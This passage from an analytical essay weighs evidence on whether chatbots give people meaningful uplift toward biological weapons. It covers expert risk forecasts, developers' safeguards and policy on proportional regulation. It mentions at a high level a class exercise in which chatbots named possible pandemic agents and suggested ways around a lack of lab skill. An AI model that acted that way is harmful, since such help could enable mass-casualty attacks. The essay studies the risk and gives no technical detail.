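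His proposed remedy changed more. In February 2026 he recommended strict access controls for the most dangerous capabilities, but in April he wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the barriers to biological capability were dropping and that the hope of preventing misuse by controlling access was becoming "less and less defensible". He wanted society to be "ready to respond to anything" instead. The two positions are compatible if he means that controls are necessary but will sometimes fail. However, he cited no new measurement to support the change, and he was explaining why he had just taken a job building rapid responses.

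Titus's podcast page lists two later essays, from 14 and 21 April, neither about chatbots. He does not appear to have published anything on uplift since then, so his verdict of "modest" applies only to the models of mid-2025.

### The cost of each error

Titus warns about both false positives and false negatives because he thinks either would do harm. Many people could die in an attack if policymakers miss a real danger. But Titus told the senators that needless restrictions on AI will also cause deaths by delaying new drugs, and hunger by stalling food production. He called this a doomsday scenario that the public debate leaves out.

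He also thinks restriction could increase the biological danger. Scientists might need AI and automated laboratories to respond to a new pathogen, and in March 2025 he wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that future tools could produce vaccine candidates within days instead of months. In *A Vignette*, the sketch of a meeting between the two camps that he published there in January 2026, he added that blanket restrictions would not stop the work. Large companies with legal departments would carry on, small laboratories would struggle, and some researchers would move to countries with weaker oversight.

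Policymakers would need three numbers to weigh the errors against each other: how much a restriction lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe (*p*), how many people the catastrophe would kill (*D*), and how many people die each year because of the restriction (*C*). On a simple count of lives, the restriction is worthwhile if *p* × *D* is greater than *C*. Titus asked the Senate to consult economists about the costs of acting and of not acting, but he gives none of these numbers.

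Others have guessed at the probability. In the interview *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1–2%. The Forecasting Research Institute published a similar figure in 2025 after surveying experts and skilled forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if LLMs could match top virologists at troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if models also had safeguards and DNA orders were screened.

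If those safeguards lower the yearly risk by 1.1 percentage points, they save an average of 1,100 lives a year from an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or 110,000 from one that kills 10 million. The result is only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, which are opinions. But it shows how much the number of lives saved depends on the size of the epidemic, and that if the epidemic is small, a restriction that delays an important drug could cause more deaths than it prevents.

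The harm a restriction does also depends on what it covers. A moratorium on AI in biology could delay many medicines, whereas a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about dangerous pathogens would inconvenience some virologists and leave most drug research unaffected. The losses of drugs and food that Titus describes are much more likely to follow from a moratorium than from a filter, so his argument is stronger against broad limits on design tools than against safeguards on chatbots. This agrees with his own rule in The Connected Ideas Project's *AI & Bio*, the essay with the librarian comparison: "Different tools, different risks, different rules."

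Titus has spent much of his career in the industry whose losses he stresses. Besides his work at Avidity, he led AI efforts at Colossal Biosciences and Google Cloud, according to Alloy Therapeutics. In The Connected Ideas Project's *Who Decides the Zone of Proportionality?*, he observed that people who gain from a technology, including developers and investors, tend to emphasise its opportunities. That applies to him too. The harm to patients is no less real because of it, but it is a reason to want someone else's estimate of that harm.

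### Why some experts are alarmed

Brent and McKelvey, whose 2025 paper for RAND criticised existing safety tests, dispute the idea that the need for laboratory skill protects the public. They argue that much of what specialists call tacit knowledge can be put into words. They note that people without formal training have done difficult technical work before, including the Norwegian extremist who made his own explosives for an attack in 2011, and that scientists have documented the construction of pathogens in detail. They broke such work into elements that text can describe, and judged that three LLMs available in 2024 could describe them accurately.

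Making explosives differs from working with living organisms, and a correct description doesn't prove that a reader could follow it. Brent and McKelvey didn't compare novices using a model with novices using only the internet, so their test cannot measure uplift. Their argument is still a good reply to anyone who treats tacit knowledge as a fixed barrier. If a model can explain what a failed culture looks like and how to correct it, some of that knowledge can be put into words. Brent and McKelvey also criticise testing only novices, which overlooks people who already have some of the skills.

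Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects models to lower the skill barrier for novices too. In a 2023 paper, *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?*, he and four colleagues described a class exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named possible pandemic agents and suggested ways around a lack of laboratory skill. Esvelt and his colleagues predicted that once scientists had credibly identified such agents, LLMs would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The exercise had no internet-only group, the gap Titus complained about that year. The 2026 trial gave little support to the prediction for mid-2025 models, but the trial was too small to refute it.

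By 2026 large institutions had joined the alarmed side. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* describes LLMs as able to give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the engineering of a pathogen. In August, RAND (2026) announced a strategy of nine safeguards and warned that AI was lowering technical, operational and motivational barriers to an attack. RAND's 2024 study, which used models from 2023, had found no significant effect. Neither announcement compares AI with the internet, so Titus could ask both institutions how much of the danger is new.

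### Why developers stopped waiting for proof

AI companies faced the question before good evidence existed. An exam can rule out a weak model as a threat with little effort, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to help anyone much. Once a model passes, the company needs an experiment with people, and the company may have released a newer model by the time a laboratory trial ends.

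Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter protection, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain weapons capable of mass harm. The company had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had with earlier models. In one of its tests, people who planned with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic added filters that monitor conversations for dangerous biological requests and tightened security against theft of the model. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

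OpenAI's policy also gives an unusual answer to Titus's question about the baseline, by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Suppose each new model makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the model before it. Each one looks fairly harmless compared with its predecessor, but after four models the novice is about 2.9 times as likely to succeed. A fixed baseline reveals that growth. Titus's phrase to the Senate, risk "currently present without AI tools", implies a similar baseline. Testing against it is becoming harder, though, because search engines now give AI-written answers, so an internet-only group may not be free of AI.

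The companies' concern has since widened beyond novices. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and limited the unrestricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to approved cyber defenders (mattsbiodefense, 2026, *Five Things*). In the system card, its account of the two models' tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

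These are a company's judgements about its own product, and outsiders can rarely check them. In one exception, SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio calls this review, which Homeland Security News Wire lists, the first of its kind. SecureBio is not neutral either, because Esvelt helped found it.

### The sceptical case and its date

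Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues set out the sceptical case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* in December 2024. They argued that a claim that AI increases biological risk needs a sound account of how the harm would come about and a reliable way to test it. They examined the research on two such accounts. In one, LLMs give people information and plans, and in the other, design tools help people make something new. They found that many of the studies were speculative, used immature methods or reported too little of what the researchers had done. They concluded that the models and tools of the time did not pose an immediate risk.

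That was a reasonable judgement of the evidence in 2024, before anyone had run a large laboratory trial. Several of the authors worked for Cohere, a company that develops LLMs, so this camp has commercial interests too. But the paper made no forecast, and its authors called for better research on how future models might add to the risk.

Some of that research now exists, and it has weakened the conclusion more than the argument. LLMs have outscored most virologists and improved novices' work on computer tasks, so a sceptic can no longer say that models lack relevant knowledge or that nobody has found any uplift. But the demand for a tested account of the whole path to harm still stands, because the best laboratory evidence is still one trial with an uncertain result, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

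### Who has to prove what, and about whom

Peppin and colleagues put the burden of proof on people who claim that a model is dangerous. Developers with precautionary safeguards have accepted the opposite burden, since they keep those safeguards on a model until they can show that it is safe enough. Titus officially puts the burden on neither side, because he wants measurements that could reveal an error in either direction. In practice he leans towards the sceptics. He asks people who warn about AI for a baseline, but he doesn't ask the same of people who warn about restriction. By his own standard, they should also have to estimate how many drugs a given rule would delay, compared with how many are delayed already.

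The camps also worry about different people. Esvelt's prediction is about people with little or no training, while Brent and McKelvey want tests to include skilled people. RAND's strategy covers both, because cutting off materials and information may stop someone working alone, but a well-funded group or a state may be deterred only by higher costs or a greater chance of being caught.

In a March 2025 essay, Titus reassured readers about amateurs by arguing that AI depends on experts. He did not pursue the possibility that, if AI helps experts most, it could also help a hostile expert most. He came closer to it a year later in The Connected Ideas Project, where he gave biosecurity and workforce training as the two reasons for testing trained biologists alongside novices.

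### Acting before the data arrive

Titus says policymakers should in the meantime aim for "proportionality", meaning that the strictness of a rule should match the risk. In The Connected Ideas Project's *Zones of Proportionality*, published on 3 February 2026, he sorts technologies by how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how closely the system is connected to others, and how many people have the capability.

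| Zone | Examples from biology | What Titus recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Green | AI that suggests hypotheses; models whose output only an expert can interpret | Light oversight and fast experimentation |
| Orange | Tools with both legitimate uses and potential for misuse | Audits, staged release, access controls and human supervision |
| Red | Capabilities that enable large-scale biological harm | Strict access controls, formal approval and international coordination |

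Titus does not say which zone chatbots belong in. A general chatbot with filters fits his description of an orange technology, and his recommendations for that zone are close to what developers already do. A chatbot that could guide a novice all the way to a weapon would be red. Deciding between the two requires a judgement about uplift, and nobody has a figure for it.

The essay partly resolves this, because likelihood is not among its four questions. Policymakers can see that a pandemic would be severe and irreversible without knowing how probable it is. But if they ignore likelihood altogether, they could place almost any model that knows some virology in the red zone, and Titus warns against this kind of inflation. Three weeks earlier, in The Connected Ideas Project's *The Collapse of Proportionality*, he had included likelihood in his list. He wrote there that severe and irreversible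 risks justify precaution, and that proportionality "does not mean minimizing harm". So he accepts some restriction before there is proof, unlike anyone who would wait for a significant result.

RAND's more practical reason not to wait is that some safeguards will take years to build. If society starts only when the danger is undeniable, it will be unprotected for those years. Several of RAND's nine measures, such as early warning and rapid outbreak response, would also help against natural epidemics, so they would be useful even if the fears about chatbots proved exaggerated. They also resemble the readiness that Titus has argued for since April 2026. The main difference is that RAND also wants controls on models and materials, in which Titus has been losing confidence.

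Titus also thinks no single group should assign the zones. He wants technical experts, specialists in the field, governing bodies and affected communities to take part, record their disagreements and revise the result as evidence arrives. At present, developers largely make this decision about their own models. A wider process would be more legitimate but probably slower, so a chatbot's zone could be out of date by the time the group had assigned it.
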